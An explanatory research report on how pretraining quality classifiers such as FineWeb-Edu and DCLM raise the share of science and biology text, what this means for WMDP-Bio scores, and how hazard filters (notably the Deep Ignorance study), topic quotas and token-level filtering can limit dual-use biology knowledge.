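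The number of websites in the sample matters as well as the number of pages. If a sample has $n$ pages, with $m$ from each site, and a fraction $\rho$ of the variation lies between sites, it is equivalent to about $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent pages. If $\rho$ is 0.5, as Ostendorff's figures suggest, then 10,000 virology pages with five from each site are equivalent to about 3,300 independent pages. That is enough to detect a doubling, but a sample drawn from a few big repositories might not be.

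The cut-offs should match those of the released corpora, which are stricter than the 15% that Wettig and colleagues kept. The count should also begin with the raw English text, because virology papers, with their tables and abbreviations, could easily be among the first pages that rule-based filters remove.

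## Why benchmark scores reward science and biology text

Developers use quality filters because models trained on filtered text score higher on benchmarks, and the benchmarks developers rely on most include many science questions. A filter that raises those scores will probably favour science text, whether or not its designers intended it to.

### What the filters gained

The main evidence for FineWeb-Edu comes from 2024, when Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The rise on MMLU from 33% to 37% sounds small, partly because guesswork supplies so much of either score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its score is then

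$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

On this crude model, $k$ rises from about 11% to 16%, so the model trained on FineWeb-Edu has learned about 50% more answers. The score on ARC rises more, from 46% to 57%, which makes sense because the classifier's prompt refers to school teaching. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu also learned faster. One reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, another open corpus, needed about 300 billion.

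DCLM's best-known result, also from 2024, is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU, close to Mistral 7B v0.3 (63%) and Llama 3 8B (66%), whose developers did not publish their training data. The classifier was not the only reason for this score. Li and colleagues also added a code dataset and a mathematics dataset to DCLM-Baseline, and for the last stretch of training they used a mix of 30% mathematics and 70% DCLM-Baseline pages that had passed a stricter cut-off. They did not train a matching model for as long without the classifier, so their shorter runs with and without it, described earlier, are much better evidence of its effect.

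Li and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens from each of the two filtered corpora. The DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8 on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 37.3, even though the FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of science text much more. The two corpora differ in other ways, and the near-copies that NVIDIA's researchers pointed out in FineWeb-Edu may have held its model back. When Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same corpus, the FineWeb-Edu classifier came out slightly ahead, by 34.3 to 33.4. A larger share of science text probably improves MMLU scores, but other factors clearly matter too.

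Later projects have mostly built on these filters. Wettig and colleagues first chose the mix of topics and formats, then used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to pick pages within each category, which raised their average score on nine tests from 54.2 to 56.2. Varshney and colleagues filtered text from just below the top quality tier of Amazon's corpus and measured how well models predicted the correct answers to test questions. Their best filter improved this measure over unfiltered text from the same tier by an average of 12.1% on reasoning tests, 9.5% on coding tests and 2.0% on knowledge tests. The gain on knowledge tests may have been smaller because the starting text had already passed a quality ranking.

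The method also works outside English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. An educational classifier trained only on English examples still picked better training text than rule-based filters.

### How much of MMLU is biology

Eleven of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological or medical: high-school biology, college biology, anatomy, medical genetics, virology, nutrition, human aging, human sexuality, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine. Another 16 cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy, computing and engineering. Together these make up nearly half of the test's subjects, while WebOrganizer's science and health topics make up only about a tenth of the tokens in its web corpus. The categories don't match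 exactly, but the gap is wide enough to give developers who want a higher MMLU score a reason to look for more science text.

Virology is one of 57 subjects in MMLU. If each subject counts equally, a ten-point gain on the virology questions raises the overall score by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to influence anyone's choice of filter. Any effect MMLU has on the share of virology text must come mostly from its much larger reward for biology and medicine in general.

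### The search for the best mixture

Wettig and colleagues estimated which mix of topics would give the best score on each benchmark. Training a large model on every candidate mix would have taken too much compute, so they trained many tiny models on different mixes and used a regression to predict how the other mixes would perform.

They first drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics, scattered around the corpus's own shares, and trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each. The 512 runs together took about 360 GPU hours, roughly twice as long as training a single one of their 1.4-billion-parameter models. They then gave each tiny model questions from a test, with five worked examples, and measured how well it predicted the correct answer:

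$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}),$$

where $B$ is the length of the answer in bytes. Lower is better. The team fitted a regression based on decision trees that predicts this loss from the topic shares. Finally, they searched through 15 rounds of half a million candidate mixtures for the one with the lowest predicted loss. A small penalty kept the result from straying too far from the original corpus, and no topic could exceed 6.5 times its original share, because the corpus would have run out of pages on it.

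The regression seems to work reasonably well. On 50 held-out mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag. The table gives the percentage of tokens for some topics, both originally and in the mixture that the search found for each test.

| Topic | Corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
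| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| History | 2.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

The MMLU mixture is 40% science and health. The science share is 6.4 times its original level, almost at the cap, so the search might have added more science if the corpus had contained enough. The health share of 14.0% is close to the 14.3% that the FineWeb-Edu classifier produces, although nobody tuned that classifier's prompt to a list of medical subjects.

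The HellaSwag mixture contains less science and health text than the original corpus, 7.4% in total, and more household, sports and fashion pages. In a separate search over formats, the best mixture for HellaSwag raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%, while the best one for MMLU raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%.

In the mixture for both tests, science stays at 25.5% but health falls to 7.1%, barely above its original share. The case for adding health text therefore depends much more on MMLU than the case for adding science does.

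A 50-million-parameter model has very little medical knowledge, so a lower loss on a medical answer may only mean that the words appeared in its training data. The search also doesn't show whether biology or another subject under the science label helped. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

They did check the mixtures on models with 1.4 billion parameters:

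| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 30.3 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| Random pages, topics tuned for MMLU | 32.3 | 52.7 | 70.2 | 52.1 |
| Random pages, topics tuned for HellaSwag | 30.1 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 51.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3 | 56.0 | 71.9 | 54.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 55.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, topics and formats tuned for both | 34.2 | 62.5 | 72.2 | 56.2 |
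| DCLM classifier, topics and formats tuned for both | 33.8 | 63.1 | 73.4 | 56.1 |

Selecting the topics tuned for MMLU raised the MMLU score by two points and the score on ARC-Easy, the easier of ARC's two sets of questions, by eight, but lowered the HellaSwag score by almost five. Filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier had a similar but smaller effect, with a HellaSwag score of 56.0 against 57.5 for the unfiltered corpus. This 1.5-point gap between single runs could be noise, but it is consistent with the trade-off Penedo and colleagues found when they set their cut-off.

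The last two rows show that the trade-off is avoidable. With the mixture tuned for both tests, the FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps its MMLU score and gains 6.5 points on HellaSwag. But that mixture contains more science text than the classifier's own selection, which is a drawback for anyone worried about biology content.

### Whether "quality" is only likeness to the tests

This supports a common criticism of quality filters, that "quality" just means likeness to whatever tests the developers chose. Developers do pick their prompts, reference texts and cut-offs by comparing test scores, and those choices matter a lot. According to Li and colleagues, changes in the details of the classifier moved the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model between 35% and 44%. A team that tries many filters and keeps the one with the best score is fitting its corpus to the tests, even if no test question enters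 the corpus.

Nait Saada and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with different reference sets, one of which was ARC-Easy. Unsurprisingly, filtering for similarity to ARC-Easy gave the best ARC-Easy scores, so the best pages for a test are the ones that resemble it.

They also found, less obviously, that with most of the reference sets, stricter filtering kept improving ARC-Easy scores while the models became worse at predicting the reference texts. For OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich text, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set even worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. So the filter can't be working simply by making the web text more like the reference set.

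The team argues that the classifier scores text higher for being rare on the web as well as for resembling the reference set, so a strict filter favours text like the part of the reference set that least resembles the ordinary web. To test this, the team split KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth's embeddings were also the closest to those of the ARC-Easy questions. Further training on that tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, but further training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

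If this is right, a subject gains most when it is common in exam-like explanatory text and rare on the web. Biology fits this well. But the experiments did not separate subjects. They also concern classifiers trained on reference sets, so they apply more directly to the DCLM classifier than to FineWeb-Edu's.

Leaked test questions make the problem worse. *Gaperon* points out that if a leaked question always ranks in the top 5%, keeping only that 5% makes it about 20 times as common in the corpus. The same ceiling, one divided by the share kept, applies to topics. The Gaperon researchers' own classifier did not significantly raise benchmark pages in the ranking, so filtering by quality doesn't inevitably have this effect.

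Researchers also disagree about how strict a filter should be. Nait Saada and colleagues varied model size, training length and the fraction of text kept, and found no clear trend in the best cut-off once they allowed for noise. They note that this conflicts with 2025 work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who rank pages by how close they are to the tests. They suggest that the other team's extrapolation explains the difference. Mohri and colleagues expect the best amount of rule-based filtering to fall to zero with enough computing power. If quality were a fixed property of pages, the best cut-off should vary less between experiments.

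Defenders of filtering have some good evidence. Removing leaked test questions from DCLM-Baseline did not lower the MMLU score or the HellaSwag score, which rose from 77.9 to 78.4. When Wettig and colleagues tuned topics and formats for MMLU and HellaSwag, the model also improved on six of the seven other tests. This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems, because nearly all of these tests consist of short multiple-choice questions.

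In the June 2026 version of their paper, Nait Saada and colleagues also report that models trained on filtered web text can outperform models trained on the reference set itself, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. They take this to mean that filtering helps mostly by removing bad text, a benefit that has little to do with any particular exam. They still conclude that a classifier's score is not a universal measure of quality, and that the classifier works by bringing the corpus closer to the evaluations.

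Both sides seem to be partly right, and the balance differs between the two classifiers. The experiment with random pages suggests that most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's benefit on these tests could come from favouring the subjects and formats that the tests reward. More of the DCLM classifier's gain could come from removing noise, or from a preference for exam-like phrasing that the topic and format labels don't capture. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that a developer whose field scores low with the classifier may end up with a worse corpus for that field. Biology scores high and may be overrepresented as a result, though that may not be a problem.

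### Whether quality filtering raises WMDP-Bio scores

The direct way to measure how a quality filter affects WMDP-Bio scores is to train two models of the same size on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, and test both. Penedo et al. and Wettig et al. ran comparisons with this design but did not test on WMDP-Bio. Experiments with hazard filters do use WMDP-Bio, but they vary that filter instead of the quality filter.

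Neither the MMLU gain nor the ARC gain can replace the missing score. If every MMLU subject counts equally, a four-point rise could come from gains of four points in every subject, from gains of about 21 points in the 11 biological and medical subjects and none elsewhere, or from gains in history and physics with no change in biology. Scores by subject would help distinguish these cases, and those for virology and medical genetics would be the most informative.

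Indirect evidence suggests that filtering raises WMDP-Bio scores. At a fixed training budget, filtered corpora contain more science and health text, and the FineWeb-Edu model predicts research papers and Wikipedia's biology pages better. Much of WMDP-Bio depends on ordinary biology, so a model that has learned more of it should score somewhat higher, even if the filter adds no specialist virology.

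The size of the effect is much harder to guess. WMDP-Bio's questions may depend on specialist papers, and the evidence that filtering makes those papers more common is weak. The effect also depends on the training budget. If a developer can train on the entire crawl, filtering reduces the number of distinct biology pages the model trains on. An increase measured on small models might therefore shrink or disappear at larger scales.

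A first test would be cheap, since Penedo and colleagues released all the models from their experiments and anyone could run WMDP-Bio on the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu versions. The result might not settle much. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, so for two models that each score $p$, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{1273}},$$

or 1.9 points when $p$ is 35%. Treating the two sets of answers as independent probably overstates the error, but a gap of less than about four points would still be hard to tell from chance, and four points is the whole gain that FineWeb-Edu brought on MMLU at this size. Larger models would give a clearer answer. The DCLM classifier raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by nearly 13 points, and a gain even half as large on WMDP-Bio would be easy to see.

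Models trained on text that the DCLM classifier selects may also score higher because they are better at answering exam-style questions in any subject. Researchers could check this by comparing the gain on WMDP-Bio with the gain on tests of similar difficulty in subjects that the filter does not favour, such as accounting. Similar gains would suggest that the model had become better at taking exams, and a much larger gain on WMDP-Bio would suggest that it had learned more biology.

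## Removing hazardous documents from a quality-filtered corpus

A developer who wants the gains of a quality classifier but less dual-use biology text can run a hazard filter on the text the classifier keeps. *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the best-documented attempt. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated DCLM-Baseline text, then on a final mix of 50 billion tokens. They trained one model on all of this text and others on what remained after hazard filtering.

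Half of the final mix was more DCLM text. Research papers from the peS2o collection made up 22.9% of its tokens and Wikipedia 7.4%, and nearly all the rest was questions or instructions with answers. The team included more science than the recipe it was following called for, because it wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio so that the filters would have something to remove. The DCLM classifier and the final mix had therefore probably each increased the share of science in the text before filtering.

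The experiment has no model trained on text that the quality classifier hadn't filtered, so it can show what a hazard filter does to a quality-filtered corpus but not how much of the hazard the classifier added.

### A keyword screen and a classifier

The first stage is a keyword screen that flags any document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178. The makers of WMDP-Bio had collected 24,453 research papers related to the test's subject matter and 66,360 papers on general biology. To build the list, the *Deep Ignorance* team had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the test-related papers and then confirm that each term was relevant. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in test-related papers. The screen runs on ordinary processors because it only looks up words.

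In a test on held-out papers and rewritten versions of them, the screen caught 98% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 58%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, which were largely general biology. The school page on vaccination from the earlier example could easily contain two of the terms and be flagged, while the mattress advert would almost certainly pass.

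The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to classifying text, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were research papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in other forms, so the team had another Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. The team also added papers on other subjects and about 60,000 DCLM documents that Llama had labelled.

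The classifier splits a long document into pieces and gives each a probability of being relevant. The filter removes the whole document if any piece's probability exceeds the threshold, which was 0.0105 (just over 1%) in the main experiments.

### What the filters removed and what they cost

Both main versions of the filter removed every pretraining document that the keyword screen flagged, about 35 million out of 410 million (8.42%). The strong filter did the same on the final mix, removing 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter instead passed the flagged documents in the final mix to the classifier and removed 4.96%.

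For the weak filter, the team then replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. A keyword screen alone removes a lot of harmless biology and medicine, which leaves less science in the corpus. Without the replacement, a lower score on WMDP-Bio could partly reflect a general shortage of science.

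The team also trained a model with a lenient filter, which used both stages throughout and raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5. This filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the final mix.

Most of the documents the filters removed from the final mix were research papers or DCLM pages. In random samples the team read, the papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology, and the DCLM pages included many non-technical articles about the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even the weak filter, with its second stage, removed a news report on oil prices, a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Such errors are unsurprising at a threshold of about 1%.

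*Deep Ignorance* says its filters probably have high false-positive rates but does not measure them on the training text. Its published counts give a rough estimate. Llama labelled about 75,000 DCLM documents that the keyword screen had flagged and marked only 11% as relevant to the filter's target. If that sample is typical, about 1% of all DCLM documents were relevant, and the other 7.5% that the screen removed were harmless. The lenient filter's 0.94% is close to this 1%, but the classifier was trained partly on the same labels, so the match isn't independent confirmation. "Relevant" means related to the science behind WMDP-Bio, which is a harmless proxy, so the share of dangerous documents is presumably much smaller.

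The filters added less than 1% to the compute for training, measured in arithmetic operations. Running both stages on all the text added 0.83%, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% came from generating the classifier's training examples with Llama models, which a developer would only need to do once.

Counting operations probably understates the compute that filtering requires. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or up to 2,880 GPU hours, which is about 18% of the 15,632 GPU hours used to train one model. This fraction would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the GPU time for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

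### What the filtered models still knew

A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions by using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models could all pick the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The team therefore also reports scores on the remaining 868 questions. For another version, with 1,076 questions, the team measures the probability the model gives each answer without seeing the other options, and counts the most probable answer as its choice.

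The table combines scores from the paper and from EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. Random guessing scores about 25% on every test listed.

| | No hazard filter | Lenient | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 0.94% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-mix documents removed | 0% | 2.02% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | not reported | 41.2 | 39.9 |
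| WMDP-Bio, without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3 | 29.4 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

Both main filters brought WMDP-Bio accuracy close to chance when the answer options were hidden. Scores on the multiple-choice version stayed about ten points above chance, and the team suspects some of that gap comes from general test-taking tricks. The weak and strong filters' results on WMDP-Bio are too close to rank them.

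The lenient filter had about 60% of the strong filter's effect on the hidden-options version while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. This fits the estimate that most of what the keyword screen removed was harmless. But the documents the lenient filter left in also matter, since the stricter filters lowered the score by another few points.

MMLU scores fell slightly, by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 points with the strong one. HellaSwag scores barely changed, as one would expect given that the filters removed little everyday text. The team had expected scores to fall more after discarding so much text, and now considers too little filtering a more common problem than too much.

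The evidence on biology is thinner. *Deep Ignorance* splits MMLU into high-school and college biology and 53 other subjects, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with what the filter targets. It presents the scores as bars in a chart rather than as numbers and describes the effects on general abilities as minor. The 53 other subjects include anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine, where an overly broad filter could do real damage that the average would hide.

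The overall MMLU score can't fill this gap, since a loss of 0.1 points could come from a drop of about three points in each of the two biology subjects. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points is too large to come from those two subjects alone, because each would have had to fall by nearly 50 points. Either the strong filter also lowered scores in other subjects or some of the drop is noise.

Unfamiliarity with the exam format doesn't explain why the weakly filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio. The filters might have removed exam-style text along with the biology, so the team trained both models on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten.

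EleutherAI also released versions of the models from before the final mix. When it had trained only on DCLM text, the unfiltered model scored 36.1 on WMDP-Bio with the options hidden, against 36.3 after the final mix. The 11 billion tokens of research papers in that mix apparently added almost nothing to the score, so the quality-filtered web text had supplied most of the knowledge that this version of the test measures. A model trained on the same web text after keyword screening scored 25.7. The final mix did raise the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score on the harder-to-guess questions from 38.3 to 43.0, perhaps because the mix contained so many questions with answers.

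Most of the gap between the filtered models and the unfiltered one remained after further training, even on text about the filtered subject. But when the prompt included relevant information, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while the open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters tested for comparison scored between 61% and 72%. A stronger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, but the limited evidence on model size suggests the opposite. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Those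 models are all much smaller than even the *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion parameters.

### How enrichment changes a hazard filter's errors

A quality classifier that raises the share of biology also changes how much harmless text a hazard filter removes by mistake. Suppose a hazard filter wrongly removes 10% of benign biology pages and 0.1% of other benign pages. If a fraction $b$ of the corpus is biology, the filter wrongly removes

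$$0.10\,b + 0.001\,(1-b)$$

of the corpus. The table compares a corpus with 5% biology and one in which a quality classifier has raised biology to 15%. All the numbers are invented, and the small share of hazardous pages is left out.

| Share of the corpus | Biology at 5% | Biology at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Benign biology wrongly removed | 0.50% | 1.50% |
| Other pages wrongly removed | 0.10% | 0.09% |
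| Total wrongly removed | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Benign biology that remains | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The same filter now wrongly removes almost three times as much of the corpus, although its error rates haven't changed. Whether this matters depends on the developer's goals. After hazard filtering, the enriched corpus still contains three times as much benign biology as the other corpus. But the filter removes 10% of the biology from both, and in the enriched corpus this includes more of the text that the quality classifier selected.

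The other kind of error is a hazardous page that gets through. With a hazardous share $h$ and recall $r$, the share that the filter misses is

$$h\,(1-r).$$

If 0.1% of a corpus is hazardous, a filter with 90% recall leaves 0.01%, and if 0.2% is hazardous, it leaves 0.02%. To cancel this doubling, the developer would have to halve the miss rate by raising recall to 95%, which would probably mean lowering the threshold and wrongly removing more biology.

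As with science text, the hazardous share can rise while the number of hazardous pages falls. Suppose a crawl of one billion pages contains one million hazardous pages, and a quality classifier keeps 10% of all pages but 20% of the hazardous ones. The hazardous share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the number of hazardous pages falls to 200,000. After a hazard filter with 90% recall, 20,000 remain, compared with 100,000 if the developer had skipped the quality classifier. With a fixed training budget, a model would train on hazardous text twice as often if the developer used the classifier, but on at most a fifth as many different hazardous pages.

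The hazard filter's precision also depends on which kind of biology the quality classifier favours. In the first corpus, with 5% biology and 0.1% hazardous pages, about 13% of the pages the hazard filter removes are truly hazardous. If general and hazardous biology both triple, this rises slightly, to about 15%. If general biology triples and hazardous pages stay at 0.1%, it falls to about 5%. A classifier that favours school biology over specialist virology would move the figure towards 5%. This would be better for safety, because the share of hazardous pages would grow less, but the developer would see much lower precision from the hazard filter.

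These examples assume that a filter's error rates stay the same as the corpus changes, which is doubtful. Harmless pages in a quality-filtered corpus are more often explanatory or academic than those in a raw crawl, so they look more like the hazardous ones. The filter might therefore wrongly remove more than 10% of them. The keyword screen's error rate was much higher, at 53%, on a test set made up largely of general biology.

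### Which filter should run first

*Deep Ignorance* removed hazardous documents from a corpus that had already been through a quality classifier, so the choice of corpus determined the order of the two filters. The order often does not affect which pages survive. If each filter scores every page separately against a fixed cut-off, a page survives only if it passes both, whichever runs first.

The DCLM pipeline keeps the top 10% of its pool, so removing hazardous pages before quality filtering changes the cut-off. For example, a hazard filter might remove 20,000 pages from a pool of one million, including 8,000 from the top 10%. If the quality classifier runs first, it keeps 100,000 pages, and the hazard filter then reduces these to 92,000. If the hazard filter runs first, it leaves 980,000 pages, and the classifier keeps the best 98,000. These are the same 92,000 pages plus 6,000 that had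 fallen just below the original cut-off.

Running the hazard filter before the quality filter automatically replaces part of the removed text with the next-best pages on any subject. A developer who runs it afterward has to make up the loss deliberately or train on less text. *Deep Ignorance* kept the amount of training equal by giving the filtered models slightly more than one pass over their data. With 8.42% removed, that means repeating about 9% of what remains. Repetition on this scale is probably harmless, but a corpus with more biology would lose more text and need more repetition.

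Running the quality classifier first saves compute, since the hazard filter then has far less text to process. In *Deep Ignorance*, the second stage used about $6.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations on the flagged part of 500 billion tokens. If the same proportion of the 240-trillion-token pool that Mohri and colleagues discuss were flagged, this stage would use about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, slightly more than training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. That would be a modest amount of compute for a company training a frontier model but a large amount for an academic group.

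The order of the filters also affects how closely the hazard classifier's training data matches the text it classifies. The web documents that Llama labelled to train ModernBERT all came from DCLM, so they had already passed a quality classifier. If ModernBERT ran at the start of the pipeline, it would have to classify advertisements, fragments and garbled text of kinds that were rare or absent in its training data. A developer who wanted to run it there would need new labelled examples from the raw crawl.

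Running the hazard filter first would let a developer score the whole crawl once and reuse the results for every later corpus, including ones built with different quality classifiers. This becomes more attractive if the best amount of quality filtering falls as compute grows, as Mohri and colleagues expect for rule-based filters, because the hazard filter would then have to process more of the crawl even if it ran second.

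### Whether 8.42% describes the wider web

In a deduplicated version of DCLM, 8.42% of documents contain at least two terms from one list. This figure should not be read as the share of the web that is hazardous. Llama's labels suggest that nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents were harmless, so the figure greatly overstates even the share of proxy content the team was looking for. DCLM is also a selected tenth of a cleaned pool, and its mix of subjects differs from the web's.

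The share of the original pool that the screen would flag can be estimated by dividing the flagged share of DCLM by the enrichment factor of flagged documents, but nobody has published that factor. If it were 2.0, the factor for science in WebOrganizer's measurements, the screen would flag about 4% of the pool. With the factor for health, 1.2, it would flag about 7%. But many flagged documents are ordinary news stories about the pandemic, and the DCLM classifier cuts the share of news by more than half. If flagged documents as a whole had a factor of 0.5, the screen would flag about 17% of the pool. The DCLM figure therefore doesn't show whether flagged documents are more or less common on the wider web than in DCLM.

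Document length also complicates the comparison. Longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms by chance, so the 8.42% of documents removed probably held more than 8.42% of the tokens. The same screen would remove a larger share of documents from a corpus with longer documents, even if the subjects were the same.

A researcher could measure the share directly by adding the keyword screen, which needs no GPUs, to the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for virology. The FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the share of science and health text much more than DCLM's does, so the screen would probably flag more than 8.42% of FineWeb-Edu, but a large part of the difference could be school biology.

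## Ways to keep useful science and limit hazardous knowledge

Much of the text that the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed was probably harmless, and some of it was the explanatory biology that quality classifiers favour. Developers can lose less useful text by setting the mix of subjects directly, or by removing short passages instead of whole documents. They can also keep the hazardous knowledge and restrict who may use it.

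### Topic quotas with quality scores

When a quality classifier ranks a whole corpus, one score determines both how much of each subject to keep and which pages. Wettig and colleagues separated these decisions by setting a token quota for each of their 576 combinations of topic and format, then filling it with the highest-scoring pages in that combination. A physics paper is then ranked against other science papers, not cooking tutorials. Each quota is the topic's target share multiplied by the format's, so academic writing on science gets 25.5% × 16.9%, or about 4.3% of the tokens.

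As described earlier, quotas tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag raised the average test score by two points for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and by one for the DCLM classifier. Training on random pages that matched the same quotas gave an average of 54.6%, slightly more than the 54.2% from pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier selected without quotas. So a developer doesn't have to accept the mix of subjects that a classifier produces, and may get better results with a different mix.

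The tuned mixture has half as much health text as the FineWeb-Edu classifier's selection, but the MMLU score barely changed. This is mild evidence that a developer can halve health text without lowering exam scores, although the extra science and the new formats may have offset lower scores on medical questions.

A generous quota also means the quality score has little effect on which documents are selected. The table shows this, in billions of tokens, for a selection of 30 billion from the 200-billion-token corpus.

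| Topic | In the corpus | Kept by the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone | Target under the tuned quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 8.2 | 4.7 (58%) | 7.7 (93%) |
| Health | 13.0 | 4.3 (33%) | 2.1 (16%) |

The actual selection probably held less science than the target, because when a combination ran out, the team took every page in it and added more of everything else. The quota for science tutorials was about 1.6 billion tokens, but the corpus would contain only about 0.3 billion if tutorials were as common in science as elsewhere.

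This doesn't show that quotas limit virology. A virology page labelled as health would face much stiffer competition than before. A page labelled as science would probably get in whatever its score, even if it is a research paper that scored lower because of the school-level prompt. Specialist virology could therefore increase a lot even while health text is halved. Wettig and colleagues were not trying to reduce hazardous knowledge, but they do suggest splitting the science topic into disciplines. A developer with a reliable virology label could then give virology its own quota.

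### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Quotas and document filters treat a page as a single unit, but many pages touch on several subjects. One example in Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* is a page about growing crops with little water that mentions food poisoning in a single sentence. A document filter must keep or drop the whole page. Rathi and Radford tried filtering only the tokens that concern the unwanted subject.

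One study tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the researchers lacked the compute to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They trained on FineWeb-Edu because, in early experiments, even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb did poorly on medical tests. This is a passing remark and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that selecting text with the educational classifier improves a model's medical knowledge.

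The researchers labelled the training data with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated such a feature at all, so it could cover a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. The researchers then trained a small model to reproduce these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

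In one version of the token filter, the model still reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also hides those tokens behind a placeholder. Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens between 3% and 50%, and found that when token filtering and document filtering did the same damage to a model's ability to predict medical papers, token filtering did less damage to its ability to predict biology papers.

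They measured the effect of model size as a slowdown,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)},$$

where $C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, $L$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the compute that a model needs to reach the same loss on unfiltered data. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the slowdown grew with size. At 1.8 billion, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. A 2026 study by Roland and colleagues, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites, found the same growth with size in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

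The figure of 7,000 may be an extrapolation. If the training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so the figure depends on extending the unfiltered models' trend to a model smaller than any in the series.

The test scores don't depend on that trend. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering made their written answers to health questions at least ten times less correct. Scores fell slightly on MMLU's biology questions but not noticeably in other subjects.

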